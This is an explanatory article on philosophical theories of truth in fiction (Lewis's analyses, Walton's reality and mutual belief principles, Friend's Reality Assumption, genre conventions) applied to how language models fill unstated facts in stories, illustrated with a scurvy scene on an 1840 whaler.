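# What AI models should treat as true in fiction and role-play when the story does not say

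## What does it mean for an unstated fact to hold in a story?

Philosophers use the phrase "truth in fiction" for the question of what makes a claim true in a story, whether or not it is true in the real world. They have mostly asked it about novels, but it has become a practical question for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these systems to write stories and play characters. An author describes only a small part of a story's world, so anyone who continues the story has to assume the rest.

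The *story world* is the situation a story or role-play describes, including everything true in it. A *stated fact* is one that the author or a participant has put into words. An *unstated fact* is true in the story world although nobody has said it.

### Holmes's nostrils

Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes is a detective who lives on Baker Street, but never that he lacks a third nostril. Readers still assume that Holmes has only two, and someone who pictured three would have misread the stories. The example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1978 paper "Truth in Fiction" set the terms of the modern debate. In a passage that D'Alessandro quotes in *Explicitism about Truth in Fiction*, Lewis adds that Holmes wears underpants, that he solved his cases without divine revelation, that he never visited the moons of Saturn, and that none of the murderers in his cases was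 a purple gnome. Lewis offers no argument for these claims, apparently because he thought them too obvious to need one.

In *Fictional Reality*, Blumberg and Holguín (2024) set out the usual way to define truth in a fiction precisely. They define a possible world as a complete and consistent way for things to be. Fic(f) is the set of worlds compatible with a fiction f, and a claim p is true in f if and only if it is true at every world in Fic(f). For example, it is true in the Holmes stories that Holmes lives on Baker Street because he lives there at every world compatible with them.

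A world where Holmes has three nostrils contradicts no sentence that Conan Doyle wrote, but if Lewis is right, it must stay out of the set. So "compatible" has to mean more than consistent with the text. The best-known candidate for the further requirement is the reality principle, under which a story world is as much like the real world as its stated facts allow.

D'Alessandro thinks nothing excludes it, because he denies that there are any unstated facts beyond what follows logically from the stated ones. He bases his argument on sequels. In *The Hobbit*, Bilbo Baggins finds a ring that makes him invisible. Tolkien later revealed in *The Lord of the Rings* that this was the One Ring, and from then on it was true in *The Hobbit* that Bilbo had found the One Ring. A sequel can do the same with almost anything an earlier book left open. Conan Doyle could have written one more story in which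 Holmes had a third nostril, and readers would have found this silly but not contradictory. D'Alessandro reasons that if it had already been true in the earlier stories that Holmes had no third nostril, readers would have found a contradiction, so it was never true in them.

D'Alessandro's argument works only if a story can add truths but never remove them. A reader who assumes that a character has two nostrils, then drops the assumption on learning that it is wrong, makes no logical mistake at either point. The assumption was a *default*, something to assume until the story, the genre or a participant indicates otherwise. D'Alessandro also admits that much the same reasoning casts doubt on stated facts, and he leaves open whether fictions contain any non-trivial truths at all. An argument with such broad consequences is better evidence that story facts can be revised than that there are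 none, and revisable facts are enough to continue a story.

### A ship's doctor in 1840

Suppose a user asks a model to play the ship's doctor on a whaler in 1840. A sailor comes to the doctor with bleeding gums and stiff knees from scurvy. The user has not said what flag the ship flies, what is in the medicine chest, or what the doctor thinks causes the disease.

The user's word "doctor" is evidence of the ship's nationality. British and French law required whaling ships to carry a surgeon, and American law did not (Watters, 2009). *English whaling surgeons* (Druett, 2013) reports the same rule for the London whalers that worked the southern Indian Ocean and the East Indies. American whalers outnumbered British ones in the Pacific by 88 to 16 in 1843, on Watters's figures, so a Pacific whaler picked at random would probably be American. One with a doctor aboard is probably not, even if the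 story never states its nationality. A modern reader's sense of a doctor's standing would be misleading, though, because the surgeon's share of the profit was smaller than the carpenter's, according to Watters.

This doctor could know the cure. The naval surgeon James Lind tested oranges and lemons on scurvy patients in 1747, and they worked. The navy was slow to act. The Royal College of Surgeons of England, in *The many forms of sea sickness*, writes that supplying lemon juice to the whole fleet became compulsory in 1795 and that the system was fully in place by 1800. But a whaler was a merchant ship, and merchant ships lagged behind. In July 1845 a reviewer of Samson-Himmelstiern's *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy* wrote in a British medical journal that scurvy had practically vanished from the navy since 1795 or 1796 but was still common in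 the merchant fleet. He welcomed a recent law that made ships on long voyages carry preventives, so a crew in 1840 had probably sailed without that protection. It is therefore plausible both that the crew has scurvy and that the doctor treats it with lemon juice.

He could not have explained why it works. Samson-Himmelstiern, chief physician to a Russian cadet corps, blamed scurvy on suppressed sweating and a miasma (bad air) that rose from the ground or gathered in ships, hospitals and prisons. He thought poor food and low spirits made it worse. His reviewer found this vague but had no settled cause to offer instead, and urged him to look for one. As late as 1859, *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* credited a polar expedition's long escape from the disease to dry air between decks, daily pumping of the bilges, flannel next to the skin and general cheerfulness. The notice considered a band very useful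 for keeping the crew cheerful. The expedition's surgeon, Alexander Armstrong, had just published a book on the subject.

Vitamin C was identified in 1932, ninety-two years after the scene on the whaler. Joseph Svirbely and Albert Szent-Györgyi, working at Szeged in Hungary, gave hexuronic acid to guinea pigs with scurvy and found that it was the vitamin. Their rival C. G. King announced the same identification on 1 April 1932, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Szeged, 1931-1947*.

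### Four questions about one line

Suppose a doctor in a story tells a sailor that foul air below decks has corrupted his blood. This line raises at least four questions, and they have different answers.

*What is true in the story world?* The sailor is short of vitamin C, assuming that bodies there work as they do here, even though nobody on the ship could say so. Blumberg and Holguín discuss a close parallel from *Crime and Punishment*, where Katerina Ivanovna has flushed cheeks and a persistent, bloody cough. They count it as true in the novel that she has tuberculosis, although Dostoevsky did not know that a bacterium caused her illness. The doctor's line about the air is false in his own world. A sentence does not become a fact of the story world just because a character says it, since characters lie and make mistakes, and as D'Alessandro points out, so do some narrators.

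The doctor may know that lemon juice cures scurvy and still believe that foul air causes it. A character's *character knowledge* is what he could know, as distinct from what is true in the story. Later sections report experiments on whether models respect it. A plot can depend on the difference between the two. Lime juice contains far less vitamin C than lemon juice, and both lose it in storage. A doctor who confidently gives a patient old lime juice may watch him get worse, and the reader can understand why even though the doctor cannot.

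The user may be a novelist who knows about vitamin C and wants the period error, or she may just as easily be a schoolchild who has never heard of scurvy and will repeat in a history essay that foul air causes it. The line and the facts of the story world are the same for both, but the line's effect on the reader depends entirely on what she already believes.

A *sincere assertion* is a first-person claim that something is true. The doctor's line is not one, because the model produces it within a *fictional frame*, the shared understanding that what is said belongs to a story. If the user stops the story to ask whether bad air really causes scurvy, she has stepped outside the frame. The model's answer is then a sincere assertion, and it should be that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy.

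A model that confuses these questions makes recognisable mistakes. If it assumes the doctor knows everything that is true in the story world, he explains vitamins to the sailor. If it treats the doctor's theory as true in the story world, the sailor recovers after a week on deck, and the story's medicine now differs from real medicine although no participant chose that. If it treats the doctor's line as its own assertion, it interrupts the scene to correct him.

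### Facts that nothing settles

The sailor's lack of vitamin C is unstated but settled. Nothing settles some other unstated details, such as whether Holmes has an odd or even number of hairs on his head when he first meets Watson. Blumberg and Holguín call a claim of this sort indeterminate, meaning that it is left unsettled by what the work says or depicts, what its author intended or believed about it, and anything else of that kind. Their other examples include whether Hamlet was born on a Tuesday and whether Raskolnikov has eczema. Conan Doyle almost certainly never thought about whether the number of hairs was odd or even, so research into his papers would not produce an answer.

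On the usual reading of the definition given earlier, Holmes has an odd number of hairs at some worlds in Fic(f) and an even number at others, so neither claim is true in the stories. Blumberg and Holguín reject this. They argue that people can sensibly wonder about the hairs, and that it is hard to see what there is to wonder about if neither answer could be true. They shrink Fic(f) to a single world, where every precise question has an answer, although nobody is in a position to know what it is. Lewis had called views of that kind absurd. This philosophical disagreement changes little for a model that is writing a scene, since both sides agree that nobody can find the answer.

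Readers of a finished novel never have to settle details the story leaves open, but a participant in a live role-play often does. Suppose the user, playing the captain, asks the doctor, played by the model, how many lemons are left. The doctor could walk to the locker and count them, so it would be absurd for him to reply that the number is indeterminate. He might say "too few", and a vague answer is sometimes the best one, but if the captain insists, the model has to write a number.

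Whatever the model writes becomes *canon*, the body of facts fixed by earlier text or by the participants' agreement. Each reply works like a very short sequel in D'Alessandro's sense, because it settles what the previous reply left open. The model isn't entirely free in what it adds, since new details should fit the rest of the story. If a ship is months out of port and people on board have scurvy, six shrivelled lemons would be plausible, but four hundred fresh ones would make the scurvy hard to explain.

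### How a model comes to fill a gap

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually at random with more probable tokens more likely to be chosen, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model learns these probabilities when developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, and further training on conversations and tasks adjusts them. Many current systems also write out some reasoning before they reply, and a model can plan a scene there, but it generates that reasoning in the same way.

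This procedure does not stop when the story leaves a fact unstated. After the words "The doctor unlocked the chest and took out a", the model has to produce another token, and it will probably put an object in the chest, whether or not the user cares what the chest contains. The model need not have chosen the contents beforehand. If the user runs the scene twice, the doctor may take out lime juice the first time and a lancet the second. A participant can reduce the guesswork by writing down facts about the ship in advance, but no list covers everything the next paragraph will mention.

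Filling gaps is also a large part of understanding ordinary language. Franzén, in *Implicature and Implicit Truth in Fiction*, observes that if someone had told the Holmes stories as a report of real events, the audience would still have assumed that Holmes had two nostrils. Models learn from writing by people who leave such facts out because they expect readers to supply them. But models learn from writing of every period at once. Modern texts on scurvy often mention vitamin C, which makes the phrase likely wherever the disease comes up. A setting of 1840 counts against mentioning it, and the model has to weigh the two without being told that they conflict.

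A bad default can break the story. For example, the doctor might prescribe vitamin C, or six lemons might become thirty a few replies later, after the user has written a mutiny that depends on there being six. This is annoying, but the user can see it and object.

A schoolchild is less likely to notice an error that fits the scene. If the model makes the ship a Nantucket whaler and says the law required it to carry a surgeon, she learns false history. If fresh air cures the sailor, she may come to believe that fresh air cures scurvy. A narrator's aside about vitamin C would keep the schoolchild from being misled but spoil the scene for a novelist, so the right way to fill the gap depends partly on who is reading, which the model often does not know.

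The medicine chest poses a different risk. Costello quotes a Mr Ives, who complained that the remedies on his whaler were a hundred years out of date and named calomel and castor oil among them. Calomel is a poisonous mercury compound. A scene in which the doctor treats a feverish sailor may well need him to measure out a dose, but it hardly ever needs the number of grains. Medical writing tends to put a figure after the name of a drug, so a model is likely to add one. If the figure is real, the model has given a usable instruction where "a dose" would have been enough.

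## Should a story world match the real world unless the story says otherwise?

Under the reality principle, a story world should match the real world unless the story says otherwise. Many philosophers start from some version of this rule, and many of them later reject it. They argue most about the version Lewis developed step by step in *Truth in Fiction* (1978).

### Lewis's Analysis 1

Taken literally, "Holmes lives on Baker Street" is false, because no such man exists. Lewis treats the sentence as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives on Baker Street", which is true. A phrase like "in the Holmes stories" is an *operator*, an expression that attaches to a sentence and makes a new one with its own conditions for being true. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* compares this operator to reports of belief. It is true that the astronomer Le Verrier believed a planet called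 Vulcan disturbed Mercury's orbit, although there is no Vulcan.

The operator also allows for details that nothing settles. Badura (2016) points out in *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision* that it is neither true in *The Lord of the Rings* that Frodo is left-handed nor true that he is right-handed.

To say when a sentence with the operator is true, Lewis needs to pick out the right possible worlds. García-Carpintero reports two reasons why Lewis was not satisfied with choosing the worlds where the events of the plot happen. First, readers may have to work out what is true in a story before they can say what its plot is, so the definition may be circular. The second reason came from the philosopher Saul Kripke. The Sherlock Holmes stories would still be fiction even if, by coincidence, a real detective whom Conan Doyle had never heard of had lived exactly the life they describe.

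Lewis's solution was to treat storytelling as pretence. Conan Doyle pretends to be a doctor named Watson who is publishing a truthful memoir. What is true in the story therefore depends on the worlds where somebody tells the same story as known fact. The real world cannot be one of them, even if its events happen to match the story, because here Conan Doyle made the story up.

Some of those worlds still give Holmes a third nostril, which a truthful Watson never mentions. Analysis 1 deals with them by ranking the worlds. Let T(f) be the set of possible worlds where somebody tells f as known fact. Then:

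*φ is true in f if and only if some world in T(f) where φ holds is closer to the actual world than every world in T(f) where φ fails.*

If T(f) has a group of closest worlds, this is equivalent to φ holding at all of them. Blumberg and Holguín call the set of those worlds Fic(f). If T(f) is empty, as it is for a story that contradicts itself, every claim comes out true.

For Lewis, one world is closer to ours than another if it differs less from ours on balance, which people have to judge by intuition. Franzén (2021), in *Fictional truth*, illustrates this judgement with a dispute about conditionals. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that Lewis's theory makes it false, because a world where a small miracle stops the launch is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered that when people judge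 closeness, a match in particular facts counts only up to shortly before the event. After that, a match in the laws of nature counts, and history follows from those laws. Franzén thinks readers treat stories the same way.

### The sailor and the lemon juice

In the scene on the 1840 whaler, nobody has said whether lemon juice would help the sailor with scurvy. We can compare two worlds in which somebody truthfully reports the scene. In the first, lemon juice cures scurvy because it supplies the vitamin C that human bodies need. In the second, foul air causes scurvy and lemon juice does nothing. The second world differs from ours in the chemistry of every human body, and nothing in the scene requires that difference. The first world is closer to ours, so it is true in the story that lemon juice would cure the sailor.

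Analysis 1 leaves open whether there are any lemons on board and what the locker contains, because ships with lemons and ships without them are about equally like real ships.

Suppose the user writes that the sailor drank lemon juice for a month and got worse. The story world has to accommodate this, but juice that lost its vitamin C in storage departs much less from reality than a change in human biochemistry. A model that follows the rule would therefore continue with spoiled juice, or with a doctor who mistook another disease for scurvy, and fresh lemons would still cure scurvy on the next ship.

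The rule also matters to readers who learn from fiction. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis describes an understanding that an author may have with readers that the story will not depart from what the author believes about general questions. Readers who know that the author is well informed can then learn real facts from the story. Lewis warns that fiction can also spread error this way if the author is mistaken or wants to deceive. A schoolchild who reads the whaling scene relies on such an understanding, even if the model does not follow it.

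### Walton's and Ryan's versions

The philosopher Kendall Walton named the reality principle. His 1990 statement of it does not mention a storyteller. Let p1, …, pn be the primary truths of a story, the ones it establishes directly. A further claim q is true in the story if and only if q would be the case if p1, …, pn were the case. For the whaler, the question is whether lemon juice would cure such a sailor if he existed.

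Explaining what is true in a story without assuming a storyteller helps with stories that nobody could be reporting. In Julio Cortázar's half-page "Continuity of Parks", a man reads a novel whose events are really happening as he reads and end in his death. García-Carpintero argues that readers grasp this by seeing that Cortázar has written it for them to imagine, not by imagining someone who knows the facts and passes them on.

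Lewis's version works better than Walton's when the storyteller is a liar. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts about his riding and shearing until he claims to be duke of everything. The singer is pretending to tell lies, so Lewis considers worlds where somebody really is telling those lies, and in those worlds Dave is not a duke. Walton's formula gives this result only if someone has already excluded Dave's boasts from p1, …, pn.

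The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan proposed the *principle of minimal departure* in 1980. Friend (2017), in *The real foundation of fictional worlds*, summarizes it as the idea that story worlds stay as close to the actual world as possible. This summary leaves open which facts to hold fixed and how to work out the rest, both of which Lewis and Walton each try to specify. In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, Ryan also treats a fictional universe as an independent system of possibilities with its own actual world at the centre, whereas Walton's formula concerns what would be true in our world if the story's facts held.

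The three versions give the same result for the lemon juice. But neither Lewis nor Walton thought the rule worked for every story. Lewis also offered an alternative that fills gaps with the beliefs of the author's community, and Walton called the rule "seriously inadequate".

### Facts that nobody knew

If purple gnomes live hidden in some corner of the real world, then under Analysis 1 they also exist in the Holmes stories. No Holmes story rules them out, so the closest worlds where Watson tells the truth contain them too. Lewis thought it clear that the stories contain no gnomes, whatever the real world is like. The philosopher Richard Woodward gives less fanciful cases, such as the number of hairs on Napoleon's head. If Napoleon had exactly a million, then under the reality principle it is true in Nabokov's novel *Pnin* that he did. Woodward objects that Nabokov could not have known what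 was true in his own book.

Franzén replies that every theory has to accept some truths of this kind. He asks whether modern medicine could have treated Katerina Ivanovna, the consumptive in *Crime and Punishment*, and expects everyone to say yes. That answer makes sense only if she has the real disease, caused by a bacterium that Dostoevsky knew nothing about. The same reasoning applies to the whaler's sailor. A modern vitamin tablet would cure him, so he lacks vitamin C.

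This shows that a fact can be true in a story even if the author did not know it. It is weaker evidence that the gnomes exist in Conan Doyle's stories. The bacterium causes an illness that Dostoevsky describes, and the vitamin explains symptoms that the user put in the scene, but the gnomes would explain nothing that Conan Doyle wrote about.

### Facts that have nothing to do with the story

Critics also complain that the rule fills every story with irrelevant facts. In Walton's example, Tenzing and Hillary's first ascent of Mount Everest in 1953 becomes part of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". Franzén replies that, on Lewis's account of closeness, particular facts have to match only until the story begins. A world with talking bears would have diverged from ours long before 1953, so there is no reason to think that the same two men would have climbed the same mountain.

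The reply works less well for realistic fiction. A private detective in Victorian London would not obviously have changed American politics, so under the rule it may be true in the Holmes stories that Donald Trump wins the 2016 election. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds such a result absurd. According to García-Carpintero, Franzén doubts that it follows from the rule but could accept it if it did. García-Carpintero thinks arguments like this one cannot move beyond conflicting intuitions unless the two sides first say what determines the content of a fiction.

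Real-world facts that are irrelevant to a story are mostly harmless to someone continuing it. For example, a model writing about Sherlock Holmes doesn't need to decide what is true of the 2016 election in his world unless the story introduces a character from 2016.

### The snake on the bell rope

In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim along a bell rope. The zoologist Carl Gans disagreed in *Scientific American* in 1970 (quoted in Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction*, 2014). Gans took the snake to be a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and cannot perform the concertina movement needed to climb a rope. He wrote that either the snake got there some other way or the case remains unsolved.

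Lewis counted this against his own analysis. The closest worlds where Watson tells his story as known fact seem to be worlds where vipers are like real ones and Holmes is mistaken, but readers assume that Holmes solved the case.

Franzén answers that readers also take Watson to be reliable, and that Watson vouches for the solution when he writes at the end, "Such are the true facts of the death of Dr. Grimesby Roylott". The climb is then one of the primary truths. Facts about real snakes don't override it, because the rule applies only where the story leaves a gap, so snakes of that species can climb ropes in the story world.

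A second weakness of the objection is that Conan Doyle never mentions a Russell's viper. Holmes calls the animal a swamp adder, the deadliest snake in India. The herpetologist Laurence Klauber searched the scientific literature and writes, in an essay on the San Diego Natural History Museum's website, that the standard works list no swamp adder, nor any other adder in India. He thought people who identified it as Russell's viper had been careless. Because there is no real swamp adder to copy, the reality principle does not imply that swamp adders cannot climb. A world with one extra species of snake is still very close to ours, and Holmes is right in that world.

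Futility Closet asks how readers could follow Holmes's other reasoning if snakes in his world can do things that ours cannot. They can follow it because the closest worlds where the story is true differ from ours as little as possible. Even if a snake can climb ropes there, mud on a boot is still evidence of where its owner has been.

All this assumes that readers know which of a narrator's claims to trust, and they can't learn that from the reality principle. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess reports seeing ghosts, and critics have long disputed whether she is deluded. Franzén treats the two readings as two choices of primary truths. If her reports are primary truths, there are ghosts. If the primary truth is only that she makes these reports, she is probably ill, since that is the likelier explanation in the real world. Someone who applied the reality principle before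 making this choice would rule out the ghost story without considering it.

### What is merely typical

In the hard cases so far, the rule seems to put too much into a story. *Elusive Fictional Truth* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2022) describes a case where it puts in too little. Readers assume that Harry Potter does not have false teeth. But some young people do, and a world where Harry is one of them is no less like ours overall. The real world supports only the general claim that young people typically have their own teeth, which does not settle whether Harry does.

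Their explanation is that readers ignore the possibility, and that it stays out of the story for as long as readers may properly ignore it. If someone raises it seriously, the default can lapse. Similarly, readers assume that a character who sits down to write a letter writes with his hand, although some real people dictate and some write with their feet. Bourne and Caddick Bourne add that ignoring a possibility can be regrettable, for instance when people take every parent in a story to be a biological one.

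A model continuing the whaling scene constantly uses such defaults. For example, it will give the sailor two legs. The reality principle alone does not justify this, because real whalers sometimes lost a leg.

### Friend's Reality Assumption

Friend agrees that the reality principle fails as a general rule, but she thinks its critics also reject something true. She defends a weaker claim, the *Reality Assumption*: everything that is really true is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. This assumption supplies the real-world facts that readers start from when they infer new facts from stated ones, but it is not itself a rule for making those inferences.

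Far-fetched stories show the difference between Walton's formula and the Reality Assumption. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the earth is a supercomputer and a spaceship runs on improbability. Under Walton's formula, readers must work out what else would be so if all of that were the case, and Friend thinks it would be rash to conclude that people would still have ordinary human feelings. Yet readers explain the hero's reactions by ordinary psychology, and the novel would make no sense if they didn't. Under the Reality Assumption, facts about human feelings are part of the story world from the start, and strange facts about planets do not remove them.

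Friend accepts that her assumption makes it true in Voltaire's *Candide* that there was an earthquake in California in 1906 and that the Higgs boson gives particles mass. She makes this easier to accept by distinguishing three kinds of truths in a story. Readers must imagine some things to follow the plot, such as Gulliver's voyage to Lilliput, and should imagine others to appreciate the story fully, such as how wrong Gulliver is about himself. Other things matter only if the question comes up. Nobody needs to think about Gulliver's internal organs, but it would be absurd to deny that he has them. For Friend, that is enough to make it true in the story that he has organs. His eye colour doesn't meet this standard, because Swift gives readers no reason to choose blue over brown.

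She applies the same test to the Higgs boson. A reader who had to choose should imagine that physics works normally in *Candide*, because denying it would turn the book into a kind of science fiction. She also argues that nobody can tell in advance which facts unknown to the author will matter. For example, Voltaire uses the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 against the idea that this is the best of all possible worlds, and later, worse earthquakes may bear on the strength of his argument.

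The snake is less of a problem for Friend than for Lewis, because the work excludes the awkward fact about vipers and leaves the rest of zoology alone. But her assumption gives little guidance once a fact has been excluded. If the sailor drinks his lemon juice and gets worse, some real-world fact about the juice, the disease or the human body must be false in the story. She offers no rule for choosing which, but Lewis's ranking of worlds provides one. Franzén sees little disagreement between Friend's view and his own version of the reality principle, except that she doubts any finite rule could cover all stories. A model could reasonably use both, starting from Friend's stock of real facts and using Lewis's ranking to choose which to drop when the story rules some out.

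### What readers import in experiments

The most direct evidence about which facts readers carry into a story comes from *What Belongs in a Fictional World?* (Goodstein and Weisberg, 2009). As Friend describes the study, participants read three short stories, ranging from wholly realistic to very unrealistic, and judged whether statements that are true in the real world were also true in each story world. The stories did not mention these statements, which had no bearing on the characters or events. Some statements were mathematical (2+2=4), some were scientific (people have hearts), some were social conventions (nose-picking is rude), and some were contingent facts, which could have been otherwise (which city is the American capital).

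For the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the two less realistic stories, they accepted mathematical facts at the same rate but only about half of the scientific facts. Even in the least realistic story, they accepted more than a quarter of the conventions. Overall, they were more willing to accept a fact if the story was realistic and if the fact could not easily have been otherwise.

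Friend takes this as support for the Reality Assumption. The results do show that people import real facts unrelated to the plot, but they fit the assumption only loosely. None of the stories gave a reason to doubt mathematical facts such as two and two making four, so on her view participants should have accepted them every time, but they rejected about a quarter. Some may have thought they were being asked whether the fact belonged to the story in a narrower sense. The drop for scientific facts is harder to reconcile with her view. Readers seem to treat one broken law of nature as a reason to doubt others, whereas Friend's view implies that they should give up only what the story excludes. If the same holds for scurvy, readers would be more confident that lemons cure it in a story about an ordinary whaler than in one about a ship that hunts sea dragons.

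Other experiments that Friend cites measure what readers infer without being asked. In a 1992 study by Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson, participants read about Tom, who steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe has lost his job over it. The story does not say how Tom feels. Participants read a following sentence faster if it mentioned his guilt than if it mentioned pride or shyness. They might have worked out the emotion only on reaching that sentence, so a further experiment removed it and asked participants to pronounce a printed word as fast as they could. They were slower to pronounce words that did not match the implied emotion. In 1994, Haenggi, Gernsbacher and Bolliger found the same reading-time result for locations as well as emotions, in both skilled and less skilled readers.

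Readers find it hard to set aside defaults this automatic. Graesser and colleagues tested this in 1998 with chapters of Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, where time runs in a circle, backwards or not at all. Most participants correctly judged inferences that fitted ordinary time. Only those with literary training had any success with inferences that depended on the chapter's version of time, and the others did about as well as guessing.

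None of these studies can show that story worlds match reality rather than readers' beliefs about it. Goodstein and Weisberg's examples are true, but most adults also know them, so the results would look the same if readers filled gaps from common knowledge. To separate the two rules, an experimenter would need a fact that participants get wrong. For example, people who think bad air causes scurvy will expect the sailor to recover on deck, but under the reality principle they are mistaken about the story.

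## Should shared beliefs, genre or the author's hints fill the gaps instead?

If shared beliefs fill a story's gaps, rather than facts, a reader who expects the sailor to recover in fresh air may be right about the story even though fresh air doesn't cure scurvy. In 1978 Lewis published one analysis based on facts and another based on shared beliefs, and he never chose between them. Other philosophers have looked to genre or the author's hints, and a few doubt that there is any truth about what a story leaves out.

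### Lewis's Analysis 2 and the mutual belief principle

Under Analysis 1, a fact that nobody knows can be true in a story, so if undiscovered purple gnomes existed, they could also exist in the Holmes stories. Lewis's second analysis rules them out by measuring closeness to the world as the author's community believed it to be.

No community has an opinion on everything, so many possible worlds fit its beliefs. Lewis counts only *overt* beliefs, which nearly everyone in the community holds, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds, and so on. The community's *collective belief worlds* are the worlds where all its overt beliefs are true. As before, T(f) is the set of worlds where somebody tells the story f as known fact. Analysis 2 is then:

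*φ is true in f if and only if, for every collective belief world w of the community where f originated, some world in T(f) where φ holds is closer to w than every world in T(f) where φ fails.*

As with Analysis 1, every claim is true in the story if T(f) is empty. Victorian readers overtly believed that there are no purple gnomes, so there are none in the Holmes stories, even if some exist in the real world.

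Walton's *mutual belief principle* has much the same effect without a storyteller. If p1, …, pn are the primary truths of a story, then:

*q is true in the story if and only if the members of the author's society mutually believe that q would be the case if p1, …, pn were the case.*

Both versions suit old stories about the supernatural. Bourne and Caddick Bourne point out that on this principle witches may exist in a seventeenth-century story, though they do not exist in *Rocky*. The philosopher Ira Newman applies the principle to *Hamlet*. Given what people in Shakespeare's society believed, we can infer that the ghost is not a hallucination and can walk through walls.

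### A tale for readers who blamed damp air

Suppose a magazine prints a short story in 1840 about a sailor who lies sick with scurvy in a damp berth below decks. The captain moves him to a dry cabin beside the stove, and the story ends there, without mentioning lemons, the cause of the disease or whether the man lives. Suppose also that all the magazine's readers believe damp air causes scurvy, and that each knows the others believe it.

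Under the reality principle, the sailor has scurvy because he lacks vitamin C, so a stove won't cure him and he will get worse unless his diet changes. Analysis 2 instead starts from the collective belief worlds, in all of which damp air causes scurvy. Damp air still causes it in the closest worlds where somebody tells this story as known fact, so the dry cabin will cure him.

Real readers in 1840 did not all agree about what caused scurvy. If half the magazine's readers blamed damp air and half blamed bad food, neither belief would be overt. Damp air would cause scurvy at some collective belief worlds and not at others, so Analysis 2 would leave the cause open. Knowing that some people in 1840 believed in bad air is therefore not enough for a writer to apply the analysis.

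Walton used a similar example against the reality principle. In a society that believes the earth is flat, a storyteller makes up a story about sailors who venture far out to sea. He never mentions the earth's edge, because his audience takes it for granted. Walton thinks the earth in the story has an edge, but under the reality principle it is round.

Franzén replies in *Fictional truth* that the storyteller in Walton's example implies that the earth has an edge. Whatever a storyteller implies is a primary truth, and the reality principle applies only after the primary truths are set. If the yarn did not even imply a flat earth, Franzén would see no reason to deny that its earth is round. The same reply fits the magazine tale. The author stops when the sailor reaches a dry cabin, which lets these readers know that he will live. A tale that mentioned scurvy only in passing would imply nothing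 about its cause, so the sailor would have the real disease.

The hardest cases for the mutual belief principle involve things whose nature nobody yet understood, such as Katerina Ivanovna's tuberculosis. Franzén adds the gold watch that Raskolnikov steals in the same novel. It would be worth about as much as a real watch of the period because it is made of real gold, with all of gold's properties, including those Dostoevsky's readers did not know about. A defender could answer that those readers shared the belief that Katerina had the same illness as the consumptives they knew. That makes it true in the novel that she has the real disease. But to conclude that a bacterium causes her illness, we also need a fact about the disease that none of them believed.

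### Whose beliefs count when a model is the author?

Analysis 2 depends on the community where a story originated. Conan Doyle's community is easy to identify, but a model's is not. One candidate is everyone whose writing the model learned from, including eighteenth-century physicians who blamed disease on miasma and twenty-first-century nutritionists who reject that theory. This group is not a community in Lewis's sense, because a belief is overt only if people also expect each other to hold it, and the physicians had no expectations about what the nutritionists would believe.

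The participants' shared beliefs are a better candidate. Semeijn (2023), in *Common Belief and Make-believe*, explores a change to Walton's theory that would rely on them. Walton treats fiction as a game of make-believe played with *props*, real objects that determine what is true in the game. In his best-known example, children decide that tree stumps are bears, so a stump hidden in a thicket is a bear even though none of them knows about it. Under the change Semeijn explores, a prop matters only if its existence and nature are common belief among the players, so the hidden stump is not a bear in the game.

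If a similar rule applied to a whaling scene between a user and a model, the relevant beliefs would be those the user can expect the model to take for granted. If the user is a novelist who knows about vitamin C, the mutual belief principle and the reality principle lead to the same conclusion about the sailor. A schoolchild who has never heard of scurvy shares no belief about its cause with anybody, so the mutual belief principle leaves the cause open. The model may still have to give one, and the real cause is safer because the child may remember it.

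Filling gaps with shared beliefs does harm when those beliefs are wrong. For example, many people believe that Viking warriors wore horned helmets, although archaeologists have found no evidence that they did. A model that relied on this belief would give its Vikings horned helmets and reinforce the mistake. A writer who wants the horns can ask for them, but a reader who doesn't know they are a mistake won't know to ask for a story without them.

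The mutual belief principle depends on when a story was written, so a story *set* in 1840 need not follow the beliefs of 1840. A user who asks for a whaling scene today belongs to a community that knows about vitamin C. If she asks instead for a tale that a magazine of 1840 might have printed, her request supplies a pretended author and pretended readers from that time, and the dry cabin may cure the sailor after all. A model can treat that as an instruction about this one story, without assuming period medicine whenever a date appears.

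### Why Scrulch breathes fire

Lewis imagined a story about a dragon called Scrulch, a princess and a bold knight. The story is typical of its genre, except that the author never mentions fire. Lewis thought Scrulch perhaps breathes fire anyway, because dragons in such stories do.

Scrulch's fire is a *genre convention*, a fact that readers carry into a story from others of its kind. The reality principle cannot explain it, because no real animal breathes fire, and a creature with Scrulch's wings and scales presumably wouldn't either if it existed. The mutual belief principle cannot explain it because modern readers believe only that dragons *in stories* breathe fire, not that such an animal would. Nor is fire part of the meaning of "dragon", since nobody would find a dragon without fire contradictory.

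In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis explains how facts carry over from one story to another. Readers pretend to learn history from storytellers, and they combine their sources as real historians do. To find out about the dragon Scrulch, we consider the worlds where everything we have pretended to learn about dragons, from all the stories in the same game, is honest history. In the closest of these worlds, Scrulch breathes fire. It does not matter how much of the information comes from his own story and how much from the others. Lewis adds that if we combine Conan Doyle with Agatha Christie, Holmes could arguably have solved the A.B.C. murders sooner than Poirot.

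The phrase "the same game" is the weak point. Dragons bring rain in many Chinese stories and are timid or vegetarian in plenty of children's books. If every dragon story counted, the combined history would contradict itself. Lewis offers no rule for choosing among them, but his example suggests that readers use the princess and the knight to work out which dragon stories to draw on, and would have drawn on different ones if the first paragraph had included a river god.

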